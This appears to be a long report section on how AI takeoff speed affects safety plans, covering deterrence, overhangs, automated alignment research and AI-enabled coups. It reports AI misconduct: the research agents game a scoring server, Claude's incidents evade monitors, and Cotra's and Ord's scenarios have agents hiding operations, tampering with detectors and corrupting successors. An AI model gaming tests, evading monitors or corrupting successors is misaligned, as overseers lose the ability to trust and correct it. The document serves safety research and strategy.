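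The break-in at Hugging Face involved this kind of delay. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI had failed to notice an attack lasting several days, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI now wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably catch the behaviour seen in its four incidents.

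Defenders can keep up in this way only if they let software act before a person approves each step. That is easy to accept when the software blocks a single suspicious command, but harder when it might shut down a hospital's network by mistake. The organisations with the most to lose may therefore be the slowest to adopt such defences.

AI may also become superhuman at hacking long before it is superhuman at biology or military planning. Chan and colleagues point out that such uneven progress would give society more time to respond. Governments could learn from a wave of computer attacks years before the more dangerous abilities arrived, but in a fast takeoff they might have only weeks.

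### What a four-month lead is worth

A lead in calendar time becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. If AI progresses at ten times the old pace, a developer four months ahead of its rival is ahead by forty months of old-pace progress, roughly the difference between the best AI of early 2023 and that of mid-2026.

The forty-month figure depends on the rival needing four months to repeat the leader's work. That is reasonable if each developer speeds up through its own efforts and the rival follows the same path four months later. If both speed up at the same time because they use the same published ideas, the gap stays at four months of progress at the old pace, which the rival can now cover in 12 days. If only the leader speeds up, the gap quickly becomes very large.

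| What happens to a four-month lead | Gap in old-pace progress | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 4 months | 4 months |
| Both become ten times faster through their own work, the rival four months later | 40 months | 4 months |
| Both become ten times faster at once, using shared ideas | 4 months | 12 days |
| Only the leader becomes ten times faster, and a year passes | 112 months | More than 9 years |

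Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even a slow takeoff could let one project pull far enough ahead to take over the world if it chose to. He started from Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He reasoned that a 30-year lead would have been decisive during the industrial era. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage.

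Technology companies often have leads that long. Kokotajlo also thought that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research, because they would still depend on people and their institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to build its own bomb. The leading company could also use everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that a slow takeoff would give some project a decisive advantage.

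Kokotajlo later decided that this argument was wrong. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares the developers to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind provides most of the acceleration for both cars, the distance grows only a little, and the second car needs much less than three seconds to cover it. Shared discoveries act like the wind. If they provide most of the progress, keeping a three-year lead during a tenfold acceleration is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

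He still thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work. Automating AI R&D could raise that share, because a company can use its best model for research without releasing the model or publishing its discoveries. A slow takeoff at least gives rivals more years to hire the leader's staff, copy its products and steal its secrets.

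Open models, which anyone can download and run, also spread AI's abilities. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed models by four months, and suggest that this spread could help keep any one group from becoming too powerful. Four months is a small gap at the current pace. If progress became ten times faster and the delay stayed the same, the public would be behind by as much progress as now takes forty months. The delay might also grow if the leading companies stopped publishing the ideas that open developers rely on.

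Nuclear weapons make it harder to turn a technological lead into world domination. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising a podcast interview, explains that a country can't rehearse a first strike against its actual target, so it could never be confident of success. Even a strike that destroyed 95% of a rival's arsenal would be a terrible gamble, because a rival with 200 warheads would still have ten. Deterrence holds only while the weaker country can launch its weapons, and Rodriguez's guests thought the most plausible way to stop a launch was a cyberattack on the networks linking leaders to those weapons. A country that expected to lose its deterrent might also attack first, and in a fast takeoff it would have little time to find out whether its fears were justified.

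### AI-enabled coups

A fast takeoff could help a few people seize power from within their own country, a threat that nuclear deterrence doesn't address. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how in Forethought's analysis of AI-enabled coups. The first company to automate AI research might quickly move far ahead of the others, and it might withhold its most powerful systems from the public for good safety reasons. Within the company, AI would replace many of the researchers who now need access to those systems. A few executives or officials could end up as the only people able to use the systems, and perhaps the only ones who knew what the systems could do.

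Suppose a company releases its models six months after first using them internally, and an independent auditor has to check its newest system with tools built on the released models. If AI progress became ten times faster, that six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that auditors with weaker AI might fail to find a secret loyalty that the company's own AI had helped to hide. A secretly loyal system could then build the same loyalty into its successors, including one that an army later buys.

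A coup might not require control of the whole army. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, because the plotters kept other units from intervening. A group with far better AI than anyone else might take over military robots by hacking them, or use AI to plan a more traditional coup.

Even in a slow takeoff, AI could help people seize power. Replacing soldiers and civil servants with machines takes years of manufacturing and purchasing, so a president who wanted a fully obedient workforce might benefit from the extra time. But courts, legislatures and journalists would have the same years to notice and resist. In a fast takeoff, the plotters could use AI abilities that their opponents didn't know existed.

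Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend giving several independent groups access to the best systems, checking models for secret loyalties and buying military AI from more than one supplier. They want these protections in place by the time AI can give real help with a coup. A legislature that needed a year to pass the rules would have to start a year before that point. If AI were progressing at ten times its old pace, it would advance as much in that year as it used to in ten, so legislators would have to start writing the rules when they had seen only much weaker systems.

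### When people leave the research loop

As AI takes over AI research, people are less involved in the work. Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose both the opportunity to find faults and the expertise to recognise them. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, though people were still involved in all of it.

The faster AI progresses, the more progress a company gives up when it pauses for human checks. If the pace rose tenfold, a company that stopped for two weeks to examine a new system would give up as much progress as it used to make in twenty weeks. A company with a close rival would be under great pressure to shorten the check or let another AI system do it.

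A fast takeoff also makes it harder to finish investigating one system before the next exists. Suppose researchers need six weeks to explain a strange test result. If the company builds a new generation every year, they can probably finish before the suspect system has done much to shape its successor. If it builds one every two weeks, it will have built three more by the time they have an answer, and the suspect system may have helped design all of them.

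Ord warns that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it. For example, it might choose training data that gave its successor the same goals, or weaken the tests that would have revealed them. The successor could then do the same to the next generation. Replacing the original system wouldn't solve the problem, because its replacements would already have the same fault.

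Cotra describes how something like this could follow from an incident such as July's. A group of agents would first set up a hidden operation on the AI company's computers, interfere with the systems meant to detect them, and then recruit newer and more capable models as the company built them. Meanwhile, the company would hand more and more of its work to these models, until the agents controlled how it developed AI. In August 2026, Cotra thought agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months.

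Agents that can start a hidden operation may still be far from able to take over a country, and the later steps depend on people failing to notice the operation for a long time. One reader of Cotra's essay pointed out that agents would be unlikely to have weapons or robots capable of defeating humanity within six months. Cotra answered that governments and armies might later come to depend on the compromised systems. In a slow takeoff, that dependence could take many years to develop, which would give people more time to discover the agents but also give the agents more time to improve their hiding places.

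AI could make up for some of the lost human oversight. AI monitors can read far more of a system's work than people can, and AI could also speed up research into better monitors. But companies can't yet rely on this, as Anthropic's experience shows. Some of its monitors check a model's reasoning afterward for signs of sabotage or recklessness. When Anthropic tested them on the most serious of its four incidents, they missed it because Claude's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

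Having several developers would also limit the damage, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested. If one company's systems were corrupt, a rival's systems might still be sound, and researchers could use them to look for the fault. A fast takeoff weakens this protection because the rival's systems might be too far behind to check the faulty ones.

### The costs of a slow takeoff

A slow takeoff gives people longer to misuse AI that is good enough to cause harm but not yet good enough to prevent it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious uses of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud, influence campaigns and attempts at biological misuse. If AI stayed at about this level for ten years, criminals would have that long to learn how to exploit it. Defenders would learn too, but a single successful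 attack with a biological weapon could kill many people.

In a slow takeoff, more developers would reach each dangerous level of ability before anyone had gone far beyond it. Twenty companies in eight countries would find it much harder than two companies would to agree to keep a hazardous model private, and one refusal could make the agreement useless. If open models remained four months behind, an ability that only the leading company had in January would be available to everyone by May, when that company might have advanced only slightly.

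A takeoff could also be slow because the AI is hard to understand. Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered AI modelled closely on the brain, which might be much harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer design, and might be worse at improving itself for the same reason. They thought a slow takeoff was so much better than a fast one that people should perhaps prefer this kind of AI anyway. But the extra years would be less useful if researchers spent them studying systems they couldn't understand.

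The other large drawback of a slower takeoff is that its benefits would arrive later. Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other technologies forward by years or decades. The time needed for clinical trials and manufacturing would limit this gain, as it does for vaccines. Suppose a new treatment needs ten years of research at the old pace, followed by five years of trials and manufacturing that AI can't shorten. Patients would get the treatment after six years if AI made research ten times faster, and after ten years if AI only doubled its speed.

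If the treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, 400,000 more people die because the slower takeoff delays it by four years. In a world of eight billion people, the slower takeoff would make up for that loss if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in 20,000. If there were a hundred such treatments, the reduction would have to be one in 200.

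## Which plans for reducing AI risk depend on takeoff speed?

Shlegeris argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that takeoff speed affects who will do most alignment research, and therefore what a worried specialist should work on. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people who already worry about catastrophe do most of the research. They can work like scientists in any other field, choosing a technical problem and trying to solve it.

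In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems show many of the problems of stronger ones first, and companies have to deal with them to sell their products. Specialists should then predict what companies will neglect and work on that. For example, Shlegeris came to think that developers would obviously use existing models to help judge new ones, and would set models to argue against each other so that people could spot mistakes. Researchers had proposed both ideas as ways to supervise very capable AI. If companies will use simple versions of these methods anyway, specialists can add more by working out where they fail.

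In the discussion of the post, one commenter accepted the distinction but thought it changed strategy less than Shlegeris believed, because companies fix the problems their customers can see. Facebook had a reason to change its news feed when it chased clicks and annoyed users, but it has less reason to change a feed that shows people only opinions they share, since that feed looks fine to each of them. Similarly, training a model to win human approval can teach it to hide its faults, and the danger may then be no more obvious in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Another participant answered that people who use AI every day would notice even slight misalignment.

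The events of 2026 support both. The attack on Hugging Face made misbehaviour by AI agents very public, but OpenAI didn't notice the attack while it was happening.

### Seven theories of change

A theory of change is an account of how a piece of work leads to a better outcome. The table shows how seven such theories depend on takeoff speed.

| Theory of change | What it must achieve | Time it needs | If takeoff is faster than expected | If takeoff is slower than expected |
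|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve alignment in advance | A method that works on systems nobody has built yet | Unknown, perhaps decades | Nobody has time to adapt the method | Early work may not fit the systems people eventually build |
| Learn from weaker systems | Faults found and corrected while they are still harmless | Several rounds of weeks or months | Too few rounds | Developers may fix only the visible faults |
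| Use AI for safety research | Reliable research that keeps up with AI's growing abilities | Months, if AI does nearly all of it | Human checks hold it up | AI may be too weak to help much for years |
| Keep a careful developer ahead | A lead long enough to stop and make AI safe | A lead of 1 to 12 months | Rivals may close the gap in days | Rivals may catch up before the lead is useful |
| Threaten sabotage | Rivals that can detect and stop a dangerous project | Months | The project may finish before they react | No obvious moment to act |
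| Build laws and institutions | Good rules and people able to enforce them | Years | The rules come too late | Rules go out of date, or companies weaken them |
| Strengthen defences | Secure software and protective equipment in use | Weeks for software, years for equipment | Protection only against threats people foresaw | More attackers, and years of upkeep |

### Solving alignment in advance

Takeoff speed would matter much less to alignment if researchers had a reliable alignment method before takeoff, because developers could use it from the start. But nobody knows how long it will take to find one. A commenter on Shlegeris's post points out that even a slow takeoff is too fast if the research takes a year longer than the takeoff does.

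Hiring more researchers can't always make up for a late start. Arguments take time to refine, and ideas as well supported as evolution and plate tectonics took decades to win general acceptance. Everyone with a big enough supercomputer would also have to understand and use the safety method. The commenter therefore thinks people should work directly on the technical problem now, even if they are certain takeoff will be slow. If someone could prove that no AI built with modern methods can be safe, it would be much better to have the proof now than in five years.

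The drawback, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out, is that early work may not suit the AI that people eventually build.

### Learning from weaker systems

The alternative is to find and correct faults in existing systems before more capable ones arrive. A proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog calls the safeguards in one such process "bumpers". Researchers examine a model in several ways during training. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the probable cause, rewind the training to an earlier point and try again with what they have learned. If the same kind of failure keeps recurring, they change the plan or explain why alignment looks too hard.

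Suppose a company needs five attempts to get a model right and each takes six weeks, or 30 weeks per generation. The company could make all five in a ten-year takeoff, but in a ten-week takeoff it would complete only one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) likewise doubt that people could safely correct their mistakes during a fast loop of AI improving AI.

More attempts don't help if developers learn the wrong lesson from them. Another reader of Shlegeris's post imagines engineers who correct a simulated self-driving car with 1,001 patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs. The car then behaves reasonably most of the time, but the engineers learn nothing from the patches about how to align a different AI. Developers could do a lot of work like this during a slow takeoff.

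### Using AI to do safety research

Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that AI may have to do much of the safety research if takeoff is fast. Once AI greatly speeds up the research that makes AI systems more powerful, human safety researchers will probably be too few and too slow to keep up.

Carlsmith's intermediate goal is an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could align a superintelligence unaided could also build this AI and get its help. But people might be able to build this AI and still be unable to align a superintelligence without its help.

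Using AI to do safety research requires answers about both safety and takeoff. Safety researchers have to find out whether the AI's research is honest and correct. People who study takeoff have to estimate whether AI will be good at safety research before it becomes dangerous, and how fast its abilities will be growing by then.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model. People will face a similar problem when they supervise AI more capable than themselves.

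The models in the experiment were small. The teacher had about half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the student had about four billion. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Wen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between teacher and student a training method recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

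The "best score" is what the student achieves when it learns from correct answers instead of the teacher's answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. They chose their own experiments, shared findings and code, and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score.

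The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human researchers, who only adjusted existing methods. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. They cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Agents found correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. In programming tasks, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak teacher irrelevant.

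The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another successful method failed on programming. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the gain was only half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method badly, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they started with.

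The agents did much better when each began with a different research direction. Without a starting direction, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own answers. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described proposing research directions as the only meaningful role left to people in this work.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up four months later, suggests that even this role may be shrinking. The team asked agents running the newer Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, devising ways to retrain a small model. The agents never saw the test questions, another AI model inspected their code before each run, and the team kept one benchmark hidden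 to check that the improvements were real.

For all ten faults, the agents' top method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark, and the improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

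Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also started 30 agent runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

Benchmarks can measure all ten faults. Wen and colleagues think designing good tests is replacing finding and testing ideas as the main difficulty in alignment research. AI might therefore produce a lot of cheap, useful safety research while people still can't tell whether a much more capable system is safe.

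### Research that no benchmark can check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that research done by AIs could convince a company that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs never sabotage anything.

Capability researchers can train a model, measure its performance and try again, but safety researchers can't release a powerful system just to see whether it does something catastrophic. They instead use honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal workings, and have to judge what the results mean for the real system. Human judgement on such questions is unreliable. If people reward AI for research that looks right to them, the remaining errors will tend to be ones they don't notice.

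AI agents doing research can also make mistakes that nobody would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file. (A scheming AI secretly pursues its own goals.) The model taking the test might see the name and realise that it should behave well.

Combining many studies creates another problem. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is scheming, and ten studies all clear it. Each study always clears an honest model but clears a scheming one half the time. If the studies' errors are independent, a scheming model passes all ten only once in 1,024 times, so the chance that this one is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

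Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption that would lead them all to clear a scheming model. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%, more than 90 times higher, although the test results are the same. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can write far more studies than people can compare.

Later research usually corrects this kind of mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, and physicists eventually gave up the idea because of experiments and Einstein's theory. But a company that wrongly clears a superintelligence as safe may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

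Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train AI systems to do better research. Developers could train them on questions whose answers people can check and hope the skill carries over to harder questions, or they could split a hard question into parts that people can judge. But nobody can yet reliably predict when a skill will carry over, and existing ways of splitting up questions don't handle shared errors well.

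Carlsmith is more hopeful because much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. Conceptual work is harder to check because people can only think about the argument. Carlsmith suggests that AI could first do a huge amount of experimental work, including experiments on how to check conceptual arguments. This order is sensible if there is time for it, but in a fast takeoff, a company might need the conceptual answers before the experiments had shown how far to trust them.

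### When safety research falls behind

Even if AI does excellent safety research, the work that people still do can limit how much faster the research goes. Suppose people have to do 30% of the work at their usual speed, and AI does the other 70% ten times faster. A project that used to take ten months now takes three months of human work and 0.7 months of AI work, or 3.7 months in total, which makes safety research only 2.7 times faster. If AI did its share instantly, the research would still be only 3.3 times faster.

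Capability research might speed up more than safety research. If people have to do only 10% of capability research, the same AI makes it 5.3 times faster. Suppose that without AI's help, superintelligence is ten years away and the necessary safety research takes six. Researchers would finish with four years to spare. With AI's help, superintelligence arrives in 1.9 years but the safety research takes 2.2, so they finish about four months too late.

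A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* worries that capability research may be easier to automate than safety research, however hard people work on automating the latter. The commenter reasons that companies can measure capability through revenue and, later, through the world's output of chips and electricity, and can try again if a capability project fails. Alignment depends on fallible human judgement, and a failure may be permanent.

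Safety research could still keep up in a fast takeoff if AI sped it up too. If it went 5.3 times faster, researchers would finish in 1.1 years, comfortably before superintelligence. Each step in capability requires enough safety research, which AI can in principle do at any pace. A shortage of calendar time becomes a problem where people have to check results, debate what they mean or decide whether to continue.

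A company can improve the balance by giving more of its computing power to safety research. It can also cut human checks, but the ten studies show how badly that could go. Carlsmith thinks extra time would remain extremely valuable even if expert-level AI did the research.

### A careful developer with a lead

A company ahead of its rivals could gain time by stopping work on capability and using its AI for safety research. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts plans by how much time political support would allow. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and the US government might secure one to three. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months, while a small safety team in an unsupportive company would have very little time.

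*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) describes the plan for a single company in detail, assuming a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company keeps improving its AI until the AI could run both capability and safety research if it were aligned. The company then pauses, spends most of its lead making the AI trustworthy, and hands the management of AI development over to it.

If the company pauses later, it has more capable AI to help with the safety work, but it also has to control more dangerous AI that may be scheming. It also has to save part of its lead for after the handover, when the AI will need time to make its own successors safe.

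Suppose an AI company is six months ahead of its rivals and pauses for five of those months to work on safety. If AI makes safety research 2.7 times faster, the pause provides 13.5 months' worth of research at the normal pace. But if shared ideas make all the developers ten times faster, a rival could close the six-month gap in about 18 days. In a slower takeoff, the lead may disappear before the company's AI is good enough to make a pause worthwhile.

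The roadmap calls AI takeover arguably the most likely outcome of this plan, which is meant for a world where nobody has secured more time. It also considers whether the company should put everything into safety research, offer the results to its rivals and let them overtake it. Chief executives would probably refuse, and the rivals might not use the research properly. Another option is to copy human brains into computers so that people could think as fast as AI. That might take three to five years even with powerful AI and enormous investment, far longer than the company's lead.

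### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to prevent one another from gaining such a lead. If one country seemed about to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the rest, the others could hack its data centres or, in the extreme case, bomb them. A government that expected this would have little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

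Advocates of deterrence through threats of sabotage think it is already the default, since no great power would let a rival become unbeatable. They are sceptical of a voluntary halt, because countries couldn't verify it and their armed forces would want the abilities it prohibited. They also oppose a secret national project to win the AI race, which rivals would probably discover and attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics by arguing that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make those threats a stable deterrent.

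Deterrence works best at an intermediate speed. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a very fast takeoff could take a rival by surprise, while a very slow one might never give any country a frightening lead. Suppose a rival's spies need four weeks to learn that a project has automated its research, the rival government needs four more to decide what to do, and its hackers need another two to prepare. A ten-week takeoff would be over by the time the hackers were ready.

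In a slow takeoff, the rival has plenty of time but no obvious moment to act. A company that automates slightly more of its research every month never does anything as easy to detect as a missile launch. Delaney thinks that uncertainty about how much progress would provoke an attack might still make countries cautious, and that small attacks could show a rival where the limit is. But if nobody gets far enough ahead to provoke an attack, deterrence does nothing about the other dangers of a slow takeoff, such as people gradually losing influence to AI.

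Delaney estimates that deterrence has about a 25% chance of working if the United States is the leader. This is the product of three probabilities: a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if America alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would then set American AI back by half a year or more, and a 60% chance that America would give way if they did. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is more likely than not.

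The plan also conflicts with keeping a careful developer ahead, because that developer needs a large lead and strong security against theft. The lead would provoke sabotage, and the security would make it harder for rivals to see what the developer was doing or to stop it without using bombs.

### Laws, institutions and physical defences

Passing and implementing a new law may take longer than a fast takeoff. If a legislature takes a year to pass an AI law, and a regulator takes another to write the rules and hire inspectors, the law is useless in any takeoff that starts today and lasts less than two years. But if a law already in force allows an official to stop a training run after a failed safety test, the official can act within a day. To pass such a law in advance, legislators have to describe the danger before they have seen it. In a slow takeoff they can correct a bad description,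 though companies also get more time to lobby for weaker rules.

Governments might instead slow takeoff by law. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario in which America and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo describes the aim as roughly a decade of slower and more open development. One of the scenario's writers says in the discussion of *AI 2040* that the plan relies on having a huge amount of time with AI of roughly human ability. That time would also help automated safety research, because people would have years to find out which of the AI's conclusions they could trust.

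Physical defences take time to manufacture. Factories making 50 million reusable masks a month would need 20 months to equip a billion people. If they started on the first day of a ten-week takeoff, they would equip about 115 million by the end. Masks made before takeoff work equally well at any speed, as long as the threat is a germ that masks can stop. A longer takeoff gives manufacturers time to finish, but governments then have to maintain the stock for years and protect people from a growing number of attackers.

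AI can help more quickly with software defences. Carlsmith expects AI's work on computer security to be easier to check than its conceptual work on alignment, so people could rely on the security work sooner. None of these defences would necessarily stop a misaligned superintelligence, which could look for a weakness nobody had prepared for. They are more useful against human attackers and weaker AI systems.

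### Wei Dai's success stories

In 2019 the researcher Wei Dai made an earlier list of this kind, describing five "success stories" in which AI safety research leads to a good outcome:

- An autonomous superintelligence takes over the world and runs it according to human values.
- A limited AI performs one decisive act for its users, then stops and waits for instructions.
- AI systems follow their users' wishes and compete successfully with unaligned AI.
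- Governments hold back the most powerful AI while people use safer, limited systems to cure diseases and improve their lives.
- A leading project builds AI research assistants, which help it extend its lead and reach one of the other outcomes.

Wei Dai compared the stories by features such as how independent the AI would be, how hard it would be to make safe, and whether the story needed global cooperation. Takeoff speed wasn't one of these features, but the size of the lead the AI would need over its competitors was. The superintelligence that runs the world and the AI that performs a decisive act both need a large lead, which a project could gain more easily in a fast takeoff, while the AI systems that compete on their users' behalf need none. One participant in the discussion was confused because each story's name could mean either the AI alone or the AI together with assumptions such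 as a very fast takeoff.

Wei Dai's list starts from the kind of AI people would build, while Greenblatt's plans start from how much time people would have. The story on Wei Dai's list that comes closest to the plans of 2026 is the one about research assistants. Wei Dai thought making such assistants safe would have low difficulty, but work by Bowkis and colleagues suggests this was too optimistic for assistants that do most of the alignment research.

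### Plans that tolerate any speed

Plans that people can complete before takeoff depend least on its speed. A proven alignment method, a law already in force and a stockpile of masks are as available in a ten-week takeoff as in a ten-year one. These plans depend instead on when takeoff begins, because they fail if people haven't finished them by then.

Learning from weaker systems depends on a slow takeoff, as does any plan to write new laws once the danger is clear. Deterrence and plans that rely on a careful developer's lead work best if takeoff lasts between several months and a few years. Automated safety research could work at almost any speed if people had very little left to do. It mainly depends on AI becoming good at safety research, and on people being able to trust the results, before AI becomes too dangerous to control.

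In practice, a plan usually depends on several uncertain assumptions. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions behind Google's safety plan of April 2025 and argues that the plan fails if any one of them does not hold. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold would be 43%. The essay recommends plans that could succeed in several ways.

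Extra plans add little if they all need the same kind of takeoff. Suppose slow and fast takeoffs are equally likely, and two independent plans each have an 80% chance of success in a slow takeoff but none in a fast one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 48%. Adding a third plan of the same kind raises this to just under 50%. Adding instead a plan that works only in a fast takeoff, with a 40% chance of success there, raises it to 68%.

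## Can takeoff be slowed, and would slowing it help?

People could slow a takeoff by making it start later or last longer. Delaying the start can also make the takeoff shorter. For example, if governments banned large training runs for two years while factories kept making AI chips, takeoff would start later, but companies would then have far more computing power to drive it.

| Action | When takeoff starts | How long it lasts |
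|---|---|---|
| Ban large training runs for two years while chip production grows | Later | Probably shorter |
| Ban the training runs and stop adding AI chips too | Later | About as long as before |
| Use every improvement as soon as possible | Earlier | Possibly longer |
| Make companies wait before a new model may help with AI research | Slightly later | Longer |
| Let AI's abilities rise only on an agreed schedule | Depends on the schedule | As long as the schedule holds |

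### The overhang argument

An overhang is a stock of unused computing power, or of known methods that nobody has applied, that allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities once a restraint ends. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used this idea to explain the company's earlier strategy. He wrote that many people there thought an early start and a slow takeoff would be the safest combination, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

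*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning behind that view without fully endorsing it. When it was written, a handful of Western companies led the field. Most of them acknowledged the risks, and they needed so much computing power that they were easy to identify. Later there might be more companies in more countries, with less interest in safety. The first company to resume after a long pause might also have a huge stock of new chips to use at once.

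Suppose the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. After two years, quarterly sales of computing power are about 6.3 times as high (2^(24/9)). If sales have grown at this rate for long enough, the total stock of computing power is also about six times as large.

Suppose a takeoff needs 40 times as much computing power at its end as at its start, and nothing else matters. Chip sales would normally supply that in four years. If governments ban large training runs for two years just before takeoff begins, companies will have six times the computing power when the ban ends. They then need only about another sixfold increase, which takes two more years. The takeoff lasts two years instead of four, and it ends on the same date as without the ban.

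Chips account for only part of AI's progress, though. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guesses that better algorithms matter about as much, so a pause that also stops work on algorithms gains six months now but loses three later. On that assumption, the two-year ban adds two years before takeoff but shortens takeoff from four years to three. That helps only if a year before takeoff is worth more than half as much as a year during it. Another commenter guesses that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the ban does more harm than good.

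### Limiting chips and saving time for later

Governments could avoid much of the overhang by limiting chips as well as training. Advanced chips come from a fragile supply chain spread across several countries, and one reader of the overhang argument thinks chip factories would be easier to coordinate than software companies.

But capping chip sales at their current rate wouldn't be enough. In the example above, the stock of computing power would still almost triple in two years. To prevent an overhang entirely, governments would have to stop companies from adding chips, which would cost the industry much more than a ban on training alone.

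One can also agree that time is most valuable during takeoff without concluding that takeoff should start early. Because AI can speed up safety research, a six-month halt achieves more during takeoff than before it, which is a good reason to save a difficult slowdown until then. But if governments can arrange that slowdown anyway, starting takeoff early only reduces the time to prepare. Even the writers who set out OpenAI's argument agree that a later start would be safer if takeoff were equally slow.

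Another commenter objects that companies can't just choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies have more control over when takeoff starts. A company that hurries to use up an overhang is therefore certain to lose preparation time, but may not get a slow takeoff in return. Hurrying looks better if the company can also slow research once takeoff is under way.

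### Davidson's warning signs

In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson proposed a rule for when AI companies should stop, based on two warning signs. The first is that AI has doubled the pace of software progress, so that a company makes three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–2023 rate, in less than 18 months. The second is that AI can do a wide range of difficult AI research tasks by itself. Davidson included the second sign in case a new model suddenly accelerated progress in a way that measurements of past progress would miss.

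A company that saw either sign would pause unless it already had four protections: approval from a respected outside body for its riskiest decisions, security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models, ways to prevent a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors, and a commitment to use much of its AI labour to reduce risk.

Davidson also wanted companies to publish a speed limit, the fastest pace at which they could safely improve AI with their current practices. The limit could rise as those practices improved. Davidson didn't think any company was ready to handle progress at ten times the normal pace.

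An outside agency matters because companies can't easily see each other's software progress. Anthropic could roughly estimate how many chips OpenAI would have, but it couldn't tell whether OpenAI's researchers had just found a much better algorithm. A company might therefore abandon its caution because it wrongly suspected that a rival was about to pull ahead. Both companies would have less to fear if they knew that the same agency had to approve each big step either of them took.

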